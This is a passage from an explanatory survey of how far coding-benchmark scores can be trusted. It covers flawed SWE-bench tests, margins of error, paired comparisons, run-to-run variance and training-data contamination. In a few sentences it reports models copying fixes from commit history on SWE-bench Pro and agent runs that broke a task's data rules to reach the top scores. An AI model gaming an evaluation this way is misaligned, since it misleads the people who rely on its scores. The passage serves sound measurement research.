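| Audit | Tasks | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 hard tasks in Verified | Serious flaws in the tests or description | 59.4% |
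| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 in Verified | Tests that are too strict | 23% |
| OpenAI, July 2026, agent-assisted | 731 in Pro | Broken tasks of any kind | 27.4% |
| OpenAI, July 2026, engineers | 731 in Pro | Broken tasks of any kind | 34.1% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 731 in Pro | Tests that are too strict | 35% |
| *SWEPatchTest* | 731 in Pro | Tests rated below 80 | 37% |

The four figures for Pro are close, but they measure different things. *SWEPatchTest* also marked tests down for weak assertions, and OpenAI's count includes tasks whose tests let incomplete fixes pass. The audits may therefore disagree about which tasks are faulty.

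A test can be too strict without ever having rejected a correct patch. To see how often correct patches had been rejected, Aggarwal and Hu collected patches that the top 30 public submissions to Verified had produced for the flagged tasks. They kept the 2,186 that had failed a test of the requested change but no regression test. Claude Opus 5.5 then loosened the tests where they checked details the prompt had left open, typically changing about 11 lines. The loosened tests still had to fail on the unfixed code and accept both the reference solution and the patches that had passed before. Of the 2,186 failed patches, 61% passed the loosened tests.

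Loosening a fair test would also let more patches pass. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen one requirement in each of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had previously failed then passed. Most of those patches came from five tasks. In four of those tasks, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the original tests had correctly rejected them.

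In another run, Claude Opus 5.5 wasn't shown the judges' findings and could leave the tests unchanged if it found them fair. It changed the tests for 82 of the 108 flagged tasks and none of the 79 control tasks. This supports the judges' findings, but it isn't independent evidence because Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the two judges.

If all the patches that passed the loosened tests were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or 6.6 to 12 percentage points. The gains would differ enough to change the ranks of 28 submissions. A submission that used GPT-5.2 would gain the most and rise from 23rd place to 14th. These gains are upper limits, since some of the patches are probably wrong.

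The figures also give a rough estimate of r, the share of correct programs that the tests reject. The top-ranked submission, from the code-analysis company Sonar using Claude Opus 4.5, passed 396 tasks and would gain 41. If all 437 patches are correct, the original tests rejected 41 of them, or about 9%. The same calculation gives 8% to 14% for the 30 submissions.

### How can scores exceed the supposed ceiling?

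Systems have passed some of the flawed tasks in both Verified and Pro. If the 82 flawed tasks in Verified were impossible, no system could score above 83.6%, but *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the top score had reached 97.0% by September 1, 2026. On Pro, the maximum score would be 72.6% if 200 broken tasks were impossible, or 65.9% if 249 were, but the best score was already 80.3% when OpenAI published its audit.

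A system that scores 97.0% on Verified fails only 15 tasks, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI found flawed. A model that scores 80.3% on Pro fails 144 tasks. Even if all 144 were broken, the model still passed 56 of the 200 broken tasks in the agent-assisted count, or 105 of the 249 in the engineers' count.

A broken task can still be solvable. A strict test rejects some correct solutions but accepts the human fix, so a model can pass by making the same choices as that fix. OpenAI described the flawed Verified tasks as extremely difficult or impossible. It chose the 138 tasks because o3 didn't solve them consistently, so o3 may have solved some of them occasionally.

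OpenAI's count of broken tasks in Pro also includes some that are too easy, because their tests are so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. This was the problem the engineers named most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the figure was 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. If those tasks weren't counted as broken, the two ceilings would rise to about 75% and 77%. Both are still below 80.3%, so weak tests are only part of the explanation.

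A model can also guess a missing detail or work it out from the surrounding code. In Aggarwal and Hu's trial, the two judges flagged four tasks that nearly all the top submissions had passed. One of these tasks required an exact error message, and another required list items in a particular order. The agents had evidently tended to make the choices that the tests expected.

Guessing and inference don't always work, though. The top 30 submissions passed an average of 31% of the flagged Verified tasks, compared with 88% of the others. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap. Among tasks that reviewers thought would take under 15 minutes, the submissions passed 41% of the flagged ones and 93% of the rest.

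A system that passed every unflagged task but only 31% of the flagged ones would score about 84%. To score 97.0%, it would have to pass at least 102 of the 117 flagged tasks, or 87%. The 30 submissions date from May 2025 to February 2026, so later systems must have improved greatly on the tasks whose prompts leave something out.

Models may have become better at inferring the missing details, but they may also have memorized them. A model trained on the human fix could reproduce a function name that the issue doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which OpenAI took as a sign of contamination. On Pro, some models copied the fix from the project's commit history. The Decoder reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had dropped Pro for this reason before OpenAI's audit.

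Aggarwal and Hu suggest a way to tell whether a model has inferred the details an issue leaves out or remembered them. Researchers could ask the model to supply those details, first using the issue and the repository, then using the issue alone. A model that can do this without seeing any code has probably either made a lucky guess or remembered the answer.

### Why adding tests can make false rejection worse

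Because a program has to pass every test, each new test can cause a correct program to fail. If each new test wrongly rejected 1% of correct programs, independently of the others, twenty such tests would reject about 18% of them. In practice, the same programs would often fail several of the tests, so the total would be lower than 18%, though adding a test could never reduce it.

New tests are most likely to reject correct programs when they come from the reference solution. Yao and colleagues point out that a reference solution does everything the prompt requires but also includes choices the prompt leaves open. Any test that compares a patch with the reference may check one of those choices. In an earlier study they cite, reviewers examined patches that behaved differently from the human fix and could confirm an error in only 28.6% of them.

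Writing tests from the prompt alone avoids this problem, but then nothing confirms that the expected answers are right, so Yao and colleagues also ran their tests on the reference solution.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to remove the reference solution's influence. The researchers showed GPT-5 the human fixes and had it write new tests for Verified, then find and generalize tests that were tied to details of those fixes. They also generated altered versions of each fix, had three models vote on which versions still behaved correctly, and loosened any test that rejected a version voted correct.

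The researchers later inspected the 500 tasks by hand and still found tests tied to the human fix in 53 of them, which they corrected. The paper calls this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but the figure is the share of tasks with an unfair test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. An unfair test might reject nearly every correct patch for its task, or none of those that models write.

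With the corrections made, the new tests rejected 19.8% of the 11,041 patches that the original tests had accepted. Yao and colleagues rejected 7.6% of accepted patches on the same benchmark. The two studies looked at patches from different systems, and *SWE-ABS* may have found more errors. But some of the difference could come from false rejections that remained after the corrections.

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies and benchmarks in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*. They warn that additional tests can reject valid alternative patches, and recommend reporting how many valid patches a stronger test suite keeps as well as how many faults it finds.

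Loosening a test so that it accepts more correct programs can also make it accept incorrect ones. According to the issue in another pylint task, pylint should stop storing data in `~/.pylint.d` and follow a standard that puts it in `~/.local/share`. The test instead expects the cache directory, and none of the top 30 submissions passed. Aggarwal and Hu's loosened version accepts almost any full path that contains the word "pylint". All 30 failed patches pass it, but so would a patch that used `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue supports.

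Each audit so far could correct scores in only one direction. Yao and colleagues re-examined only patches that had passed, which lowered scores on Verified by about 6 points. Aggarwal and Hu re-examined only failed patches and put the possible increase at 7 to 12 points at most. The two corrections can't simply be added, because they come from different models and agents.

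## How large must a score difference be before it means anything?

On HumanEval+, WizardCoder-CodeLlama solved 64.6% of the problems and ChatGPT solved 63.4%, a difference of two problems out of 164. ChatGPT could have come out ahead on a different set of 164 equally hard problems, or on a second run of the same ones. Using more problems reduces the variation due to which problems were chosen, and generating more programs per problem reduces the variation between runs.

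### The margin of error

Suppose a benchmark's N problems are a random sample from a large pool, and a model would solve a share p of that pool. Count a solved problem as 1 and a failed one as 0. A single result then has an average of p and a variance (the average squared distance from that average) of

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The variances of independent results add up, so the total number of solved problems has a variance of Np(1 − p). The solve rate is this total divided by N, which divides the variance by N². The square root of what remains is the standard error:

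SE = √(p(1 − p) / N).

In about 95% of samples, the solve rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of p. Nobody knows p, so evaluators put the measured score in its place. At 90% on 164 problems, the standard error is 2.3 points and the 95% interval is about ±4.6 points. At 80% on 500 problems, the interval is ±3.5. The table gives this margin, in percentage points, for several benchmarks:

| Problems | At a score of 50% | At 80% | At 90% |
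|---|---|---|---|
| 89 (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | ±10.4 | ±8.3 | ±6.2 |
| 164 (HumanEval) | ±7.7 | ±6.1 | ±4.6 |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | ±4.4 | ±3.5 | ±2.6 |
| 731 (SWE-bench Pro, public) | ±3.6 | ±2.9 | ±2.2 |
| 5,000 (APPS test set) | ±1.4 | ±1.1 | ±0.8 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many problems, which is expensive when each one needs its own repository and tests.

A benchmark's problems are not really a random sample from a larger pool, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, finds it useful to imagine such a pool, which stands for the skill the benchmark should measure. Hardly anyone wants a model only for HumanEval's 164 functions, so the choice of problems is a source of sampling error even though the set is fixed. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts that there is no sampling error to report in cases like a driving test with published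 questions, where the goal is to know those particular answers.

Some agent benchmarks have fewer than 100 tasks. Once models solve some of the tasks and fail others, these benchmarks are as noisy as any other test of that size, even if each success is more informative because the tasks are too hard to solve by guessing. Wang agrees that one solution to an important open problem would be convincing by itself.

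### Scores near 100%

The formula fails for very high scores. A model that solves all 164 problems gets a standard error of zero, as if its true solve rate were certain to be 100%. With one to three failures, the interval extends past 100%.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one instead of an interval based on the central limit theorem (CLT). The Wilson interval contains every true rate p within 1.96 standard errors of the measured score, with the standard error calculated from p, not from the score. For a perfect score on N problems, its lower end is N / (N + 1.96²), or 97.7% for 164 problems. For 161 out of 164 (98.2%), the interval runs from 94.8% to 99.4%.

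Bowyer and colleagues also simulated results for models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They advise against using this interval for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, whereas Wang considers it adequate above about 100. The choice of interval makes little difference for a mid-range score on HumanEval, but it matters more near the top, where many current models score.

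### Comparing two models on the same problems

If two models answer different problems, the uncertainties combine as √(SE_A² + SE_B²). But models usually face the same problems and tend to fail the same hard ones. A paired comparison uses this. Suppose two models produce these results on 164 problems:

| | Model B solved it | Model B failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Model A solved it | 115 | 15 |
| Model A failed it | 5 | 29 |

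Model A scores 79.3% and model B 73.2%. Treated as separate samples, the scores have a combined standard error of 4.7 points. The 6.1-point gap is only 1.3 times that, and two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 19% of the time.

McNemar's test excludes the 144 problems on which the models agree, because they add nothing to the difference. If the models are equally good, each of the other 20 problems is as likely to favor A as B. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5, in either direction, would then be 4.1%. This is below the conventional threshold of 5%, so the difference is significant under the paired test but not under the unpaired one.

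A lead of fewer than six problems can't reach the 5% threshold, however many problems the benchmark has. With coin tosses, the probability of a 5 to 0 split is 6.3%, and that of a 6 to 0 split is 3.1%.

In their study of system prompts, Cheng and Mastropaolo applied this test to 230 Java problems. With no solved examples in the prompt, adding a rule about following the function header raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 39.6% to 42.2%, a gain of six problems that was not significant. With three fixed examples, the same rule raised the score from 14.3% to 20.4%, a significant gain of 14 problems. The reported odds ratio of 2.17 implies that the model solved 26 problems it had previously failed and failed 12 it had previously solved. Cheng and Mastropaolo also applied the Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold when a study makes many comparisons. Without such a correction, 20 independent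 comparisons between equally good prompts would have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result at the 5% threshold.

A reader who has only two published percentages can't run McNemar's test, because it needs the results for each problem. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that when two models have similar scores, the standard error of the difference is usually about the same as that of one model's score. The margins in the first table are therefore also rough minimums for a significant difference. On HumanEval, with scores near 50% and one program per problem, the minimum is about 8 points, compared with 11 for an unpaired test.

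### Did the ranking on HumanEval+ really change?

Liu and colleagues concluded that WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama outperform ChatGPT on HumanEval+, although neither did on HumanEval. WizardCoder's lead of two problems is too small to be significant, whichever problems each model solved. Phind's lead of six, 110 problems to 104, is significant only if ChatGPT solved no problem that Phind failed, which is unlikely for two different models. For example, if Phind alone solved 16 problems and ChatGPT alone solved 10, equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time.

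The evidence that the added tests lowered the scores is much better. Liu and colleagues ran both sets of tests on the same programs, so neither kind of chance explains the drop.

WizardCoder's one-point lead over ChatGPT also depends on how the models generate programs. The scores above come from greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. When Liu and colleagues randomly sampled 200 programs per problem and averaged the results, WizardCoder scored 54.5% on HumanEval+, eight points below ChatGPT's 62.5%. Phind stayed ahead of both with 67.0%.

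### Temperature

On the original HumanEval tests, WizardCoder scored 73.2% with greedy decoding and 61.6% with sampling, a difference of 19 problems. For most models in the study, the two scores were within about two points of each other. But two papers using different decoding methods could report pass@1 scores for WizardCoder on HumanEval that differ by 11.6 points.

Temperature also affects pass@1 and pass@100 differently. In a made-up benchmark with two problems, a model at a low temperature always solves the first and always writes the same wrong program for the second, so both scores are 50%. At a high temperature, it solves the first in 80% of attempts and the second in 2%. Its pass@1 falls to 41%, but its pass@100 rises to 93% because a hundred varied attempts will probably include a correct one for each problem.

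Liu and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on most models and reported the best result for each k. The best temperature was nearly always 0.2 for pass@1 and usually 0.8 for pass@100. Phind's HumanEval scores of 71.6% at pass@1 and 96.2% at pass@100 therefore come from different settings, and a user couldn't expect both from one setting. Liu and colleagues sampled ChatGPT only at 0.8, which probably lowered its pass@1. Trying lower temperatures too might have put it further ahead of WizardCoder and closer to Phind.

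Reporting the best of several settings can raise a score even if the setting makes no difference. The highest of four equally good runs is, on average, about one standard deviation above their mean. This could add a point or more when each run uses one program per problem, but it adds very little with 200 programs per problem, as in Liu and colleagues' tests, because scores then vary little between runs.

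A low temperature isn't always best for pass@1. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran DeepSWE-preview, an open coding model unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark, on SWE-bench Verified using their own simple harness. The model solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at 0. Devstral-2, a larger model from Mistral, scored almost the same at 0.2 and at 0.

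### How many programs per problem?

Drawing several programs per problem reduces only part of the uncertainty. Miller illustrates this with a benchmark whose problems range evenly from impossible to certain for the model. The variance of a single result is 1/4. Of this, 1/12 comes from differences between problems and 1/6 from the model's varying answers to the same problem. Averaging K answers divides only the second part by K, so the variance becomes

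1/12 + 1/(6K).

Two answers per problem reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

Treating every answer as an independent problem is a common mistake that makes the margin of error too small. With 200 programs for each of HumanEval's 164 problems, there are 32,800 answers, and the simple formula gives a margin of about ±0.5 points at a score of 50%. Under Miller's assumptions, the correct margin is ±4.4 points, because there are still only 164 problems.

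Averaging helps much more when comparing similar models, because the same problems are hard for them and much of the variation between problems cancels out. Wang estimates that a paired comparison with averaging can detect differences of 2 to 4 points on HumanEval.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the randomness, even though it may take less compute than averaging several runs. In his example of true-or-false questions, the model then always gives whichever answer it was more likely to give before, right or wrong. This triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is no more precise than before, and averaging several no longer helps.

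### The same model, run again

Early evidence of how much a model's answers vary came from Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*. They asked GPT-3.5 for five programs for each of 829 problems. The table shows how often there was not a single test on which all five programs gave the same output:

| Benchmark | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
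|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 75.8% | 43.6% |
| APPS (500 problems) | 51.0% | 27.4% |
| HumanEval | 47.6% | 18.3% |

Ouyang and colleagues found that, at temperature 1, 39.6% of the HumanEval problems had one generated program that passed every test and another that passed none. This figure describes individual problems, and many of the gains and losses cancel out in a benchmark's average. They also checked 76 papers on code generation, and only 21.1% accounted for this variation.

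Temperature 0 doesn't remove the variation, because computers round their arithmetic, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the system is processing. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks. An agent then builds on that choice for the rest of the task. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in text before it acts, produced the same first 93 tokens for a Django task. One run then searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

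Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much this matters for a full benchmark. They ran three open models in two harnesses at two temperatures, ten times each, on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. They then calculated how many runs of each agent it would take to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% threshold:

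| Real difference | Standard deviation 0.7 | Standard deviation 1.5 | Standard deviation 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

The run counts come from n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)², rounded up. They apply only to comparing agents on these 500 tasks. Even after 36 runs, a one-point lead might not hold on other tasks.

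Commercial models' scores also vary between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents make repeated changes to 32 web applications, ran several of these models three times. On its scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 had standard deviations of about 0.025, so the 0.001 gap between them doesn't show that either is better. Claude Fable 5 had a standard deviation of only 0.004. But three runs give only a rough estimate, and the formula *EvoWeb* uses tends to underestimate the standard deviation when there are so few.

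Scores from identical runs vary most on a single task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. Scores varied more between identical runs of a typical pairing than between the six pairings' averages. When two pairings were compared using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

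*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that picking the best run afterwards makes the problem worse. In the flight-delay study, 10 of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, including the seven with the highest scores, so anyone who reported only the top run would have reported one that broke the rules.

### When problems are related

The standard error formula assumes that each problem is independent, but a model that understands Django well will tend to do better on many Django tasks at once. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 if problems from the same source are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always have the same result. With m problems from each source, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

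1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated ρ for SWE-bench Verified from the results of 129 public submissions. ρ was about 0.04, but even a small correlation makes scores less precise when many tasks share a repository. The standard deviation of the score was 7.1 points for 40 tasks drawn at random and 9.0 points for 20 tasks from each of two repositories, about the same as for 26 random tasks.

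The full benchmark has 500 tasks from 12 repositories. If each repository had an equal share, Qiu's estimate of ρ would widen the ±3.5 margin at a score of 80% to about ±5.5. The real margin would be even wider because nearly half the tasks come from Django. The wider margin matters to someone who wants to know how a model will do on other projects. In a paired comparison, some of the effect cancels if both models score low on the same repositories.

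Benchmarks of short problems can also contain questions that are related to each other. DS-1000 contains variants of the same questions, and HumanEval-X repeats each problem in five programming languages. Miller found that accounting for these links made the standard error 1.9 times as large for MGSM, a set of math problems translated into several languages.

### Advice on error bars

Miller recommends publishing the number of problems and the standard error beside each score, and the number of groups if the problems are related. For comparisons, Miller recommends reporting the paired difference and its interval. Wang asks benchmark maintainers to release results for every problem, ideally from several runs, so that others can make paired comparisons. Bjarnason and colleagues suggest reporting pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, next to pass@k. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview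 had a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%, so more than a third of the tasks would have mixed results over five attempts. *evalci* (2026) provides free software that calculates intervals, paired tests and corrections for multiple comparisons from a table of results.

Repeated runs are becoming more common. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five attempts per task, and the DeepSWE benchmark uses four.

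An error bar is hard to interpret unless it is clear what variation it covers. Claude Fable 5's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 have a published margin of 2.3 points, but the choice of 89 tasks alone would give a margin of roughly 6 points or more. The published figure therefore probably covers only the variation between runs and leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Wang criticizes the original Terminal-Bench paper for the same omission. Such a margin shows how much the score might change if the model attempted the same 89 tasks again, but not how well it would do on new ones.

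## Can scores from different benchmarks be compared?

Published scores for one model on one benchmark can differ by far more than chance would explain. GPT-4's scores on HumanEval range from about 66% to 88%, a difference of about 36 of its 164 problems. Comparing scores from two benchmarks is even harder, because both the problems and the way evaluators ran the tests differ.

### One model, one benchmark, different scores

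CodeGen is a family of open code models from Salesforce. In *CodeGen*, Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2022) reported a pass@1 of 29.3% on HumanEval for their best model. Zan and colleagues give the same figure in their survey. They write that they evaluated the models themselves, but in a note under the results they say they copied most scores from the original papers, so the survey doesn't independently confirm the figure. When Liu and colleagues reran CodeGen on the original HumanEval tests, the 16-billion-parameter version scored 32.2% with random sampling and 32.9% with greedy decoding.

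"CodeGen 16B" can mean any of three models. Nijkamp and colleagues trained the first mostly on English text, trained it further on six programming languages to make the second, and trained the second on Python to make the third. The models scored 14.2%, 18.3% and 29.3%, in that order. Liu and colleagues don't say which one they used, but only the Python model's score is close to the 32% they report.

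Chance explains very little of the remaining 2.9 points, because both teams sampled 200 programs per problem, which keeps the variation between runs below one point. Temperature doesn't explain the difference either, because both teams reported their best score across several temperatures, and both tried 0.2, which gave Liu and colleagues their best score.

The software that ran the models is a possible cause. Liu and colleagues used one inference program for the 16B and 6B models and another for the 2B model. Their scores were higher than the originals by 2.9 points for the 16B model and 1.6 for the 6B model, but 5.3 points lower for the 2B model. The teams may also have cut off the models' output at different points or given programs different amounts of time to run. Neither paper separates these causes.

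The gap for GPT-4 is much larger. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives 67.0% on HumanEval, while Liu and colleagues give 88.4%. OpenAI tested the base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and Liu and colleagues tested the chat model.

Two other sources help show how much this matters. *GPT-Fathom* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested many OpenAI models under the same settings. OpenAI's evaluation library, *simple evals*, lists scores for later versions of GPT-4.

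| Source and model version | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 report | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | 73.2% | 88.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues, March 2023 versions | 53.9% | 66.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues, June 2023 versions | 80.0% | 66.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues, November 2023 versions | 61.4% | 84.6% |
| *simple evals*, November 2023 version | not given | 83.7% |

In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the first two chat versions of GPT-4 scored about the same as OpenAI's base model, so training to follow instructions can't explain the gap by itself. Liu and colleagues don't say which version they used, but their paper came out before the November version, so they presumably used one of the first two. If so, nearly the same model scored 66% in one harness and 88% in another.

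The most likely remaining causes are the prompt and how the harness extracted the code. Liu and colleagues put the function header and docstring inside an instruction to write code, then took the program from the fenced block in the reply. A result for an older model suggests that Zheng and colleagues' settings made HumanEval harder than usual. They measured 24.2% for code-davinci-002, a later version of Codex, while Nijkamp and colleagues list it at 47.0%. The same model scored 67.3% on MBPP, where the prompt began with three solved problems that showed the expected format. MBPP also has different problems, so the higher score is only weak evidence that the prompt mattered.

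Testing every model with the same setting didn't guarantee a sensible ranking either. For the June 2023 versions, Zheng and colleagues found GPT-3.5 almost 14 points ahead of GPT-4, while Liu and colleagues found GPT-4 about 15 points ahead.

Equal percentages from different sources can be just as misleading. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a score of 88.4% in 2023. *simple evals* lists o3, a much later reasoning model, at the same score with its high reasoning setting. In the same list, the smaller o4-mini scores 99.3%.

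### AlphaCode's 34.2% and the 1–5% before it

Li and colleagues reported in 2022 that AlphaCode solved 34.2% of unseen problems in CodeContests, and contrasted this with earlier solve rates of about 1–5% on other contest sets. GPT-Neo's 1.1% on all of APPS and Codex's 4.1% on its introductory problems fall in this range. Much more than the model had changed between these results:

| | AlphaCode | GPT-Neo 2.7B | Codex 12B |
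|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 34.2% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Problems | CodeContests, from Codeforces | APPS, all levels | APPS, introductory |
| Extra training on contest problems | Yes | Yes | No |
| Problems newer than the training data | Yes | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Programs drawn per problem | Up to a million | 1 | 1 |
| Programs submitted | Up to 10 | 1 | 1 |
| How the system chose them | Example tests, then grouping of similar programs | No choice | No choice |
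| Languages | C++ and Python | Python | Python |
| Average tests per problem | 203.7 | About 21 | About 21 |

The stricter tests and newer problems lowered AlphaCode's score, while the extra training and the scoring rule raised it. The scoring rule alone can have a very large effect, since Codex's score rose from 4.1% to 22.8% with 1,000 filtered samples.

Li and colleagues also found that a stripped-down AlphaCode performed about as well as Codex. Zan and colleagues' survey lists a 1.1-billion-parameter version of AlphaCode at 17.1% on HumanEval, between Codex models with 0.7 billion parameters (16.2%) and 2.5 billion (21.4%). So most of AlphaCode's advantage in contests must have come from its additional training and its method of sampling and selection.

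The gap looks smaller on more similar problems. *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (2022) gives AlphaCode's solve rates as 20.4% on introductory tasks and 7.8% on competition tasks, which appear to be the levels used in APPS. Codex solved 25.0% and 3.2%, respectively, when all 1,000 of its programs counted. AlphaCode was slightly behind on the easier problems, but its solve rate on the hardest was more than twice that of Codex. Even this comparison is rough, because the paper describes AlphaCode's figures as pass@k without giving k.

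### Is the older benchmark easier, or has the model seen it?

Models usually score higher on older benchmarks. The problems may be easier, but they have also had more time to enter training data. When models score much lower on a new benchmark than on an old one, this contamination is the main alternative to the explanation that the new problems are harder.

*LiveCodeBench* (2024) collects contest problems continuously and records when each one appeared, so evaluators can test a model only on problems published after its training data ends. They can also plot the model's scores by the month the problems were published. If the scores fall suddenly around the training cutoff and stay low, the model has probably trained on the earlier problems. *LiveCodeBench* reports signs of this in DeepSeek's models, including on tasks such as repairing a faulty program.

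A low score on a newer benchmark isn't enough to prove contamination, as GPT-4o's results show. Its May 2024 version scored 91.0% on HumanEval in *simple evals*, but only 41.9% on LiveCodeBench. LiveCodeBench has three difficulty levels, and GPT-4o scored 88.3% on the easy problems, 33.2% on the medium ones and 4.2% on the hard ones. The easy score is close to the HumanEval score, so harder problems explain most of the 49-point gap.

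The overall score of 41.9% is the unweighted average of the scores on the three levels, regardless of how many problems each level has. A different weighting would give a different overall score for the same programs.

A better test compares old and new problems of the same kind. *ELABORATION* (2025), a benchmark of how models and people solve contest problems together, gives each model's unaided pass@1 on problems it may have trained on and on problems that are too new for that:

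| Model | Possibly in the training data | Too new to be in it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 66.7% | 59.3% | 7.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 38.7% | 11.9 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.5% | 38.4% | 12.1 points |
| Claude 3.5 | 48.5% | 38.1% | 10.4 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39.9% | 32.8% | 7.1 points |

GPT-4o's score fell at every difficulty level, from 80.4% to 74.1% on easy problems, from 50.5% to 31.7% on medium ones, and from 20.8% to 10.3% on hard ones. A larger share of hard problems in the newer set therefore can't explain the whole drop. The newer problems could still be somewhat harder within each level, so contamination probably accounts for at most 7 to 12 points. The five models rank in the same order on both sets, which suggests that contamination raised their scores without changing their ranking.

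*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) tested the explanation more directly. It compared how widely each Codeforces problem appears on GitHub with how often GPT-4 solved it, controlling for difficulty. For problems from before GPT-4's training cutoff, each step up on the paper's scale of GitHub presence multiplied the odds of success by 1.045. For later problems, the figure was 1.000, which means no relation. There were fewer later observations (1,378 against 6,738), but their 95% interval of 0.986 to 1.014 still excludes an effect as large as the earlier one. The difference is hard to explain unless GPT-4 benefited from copies of the older problems in its training data.

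Searching the training data for benchmark text can give a different impression. For its GPT-4 report, OpenAI took three random 50-character pieces from each problem, ignoring spaces and symbols, and looked for them in the training data. It found a match for 25% of HumanEval problems. GPT-4 scored 65.6% on the rest, only slightly below its overall score of 67.0%. These figures imply a score of about 71% on the matching problems, which is only about two more correct answers than a score of 65.6% would give.

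This result doesn't rule out a larger effect. The search used only the questions, so it ignored any solutions in the training data. It could also miss slightly altered copies, so the supposedly clean group may include problems the model had seen. On the other hand, a match doesn't prove that the model remembers the problem.

### Can models recall the answers?

In February 2026, OpenAI tested whether models could recall tasks from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the task's description, human-written fix and tests, and could change its approach after each answer. A judge model rated how much specific information the questioned model had revealed. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much of that information itself, and researchers reviewed the examples that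 OpenAI published.

All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from the code of Astropy, an astronomy library, and named the file and function that contained it. Gemini 3 Flash was given only the ID of a Django task and produced the problem and the fix.

GPT-5.2 was given part of a task description, which said that Django shouldn't query its database when the username is `None`. The model wrote the exact condition from the human fix, which also checks for a missing password. A good programmer could guess the username check from the description, so the password check is better evidence that the model had memorized the fix.

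OpenAI also saw GPT-5.2 use such knowledge while working on a Django task. The tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django added this parameter in about version 4.1.

These examples show that the models had trained on some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks that each model could recall. A model may also solve a task without using what it remembers, or recall a fix only after persistent questioning. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI found fewer and weaker cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix. Contamination could therefore explain some of the difference between a model's Verified and Pro scores, along with the longer fixes and test flaws.

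Contamination can also change the conclusions of an experiment. Kadam tested techniques for improving code quality, such as having a model revise its program after an automatic review. On the two models best at writing correct code, almost every technique lowered the HumanEval+ score, in one case by 9.94 points. On LiveCodeBench Pro contests held after the models' training cutoffs, no technique changed the score by more than the margin of error.

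Kadam concludes that much of the loss is specific to HumanEval+, which models have probably trained on and nearly solved. If a technique makes a model change a correct answer it has memorized, the model can only do worse. But a score near 100% for any reason can fall further than it can rise, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of memorization from that of a benchmark that is too easy.

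An agent with tools may also find leaked answers during a run, which can raise its score even if it never trained on them.

### How closely do scores agree?

A model that does well on one coding benchmark usually does well on others. Shibaev and colleagues define general coding capability as whatever underlying ability explains this pattern. The usual measure of agreement between two benchmarks is the correlation between their scores, which is 1 when the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.

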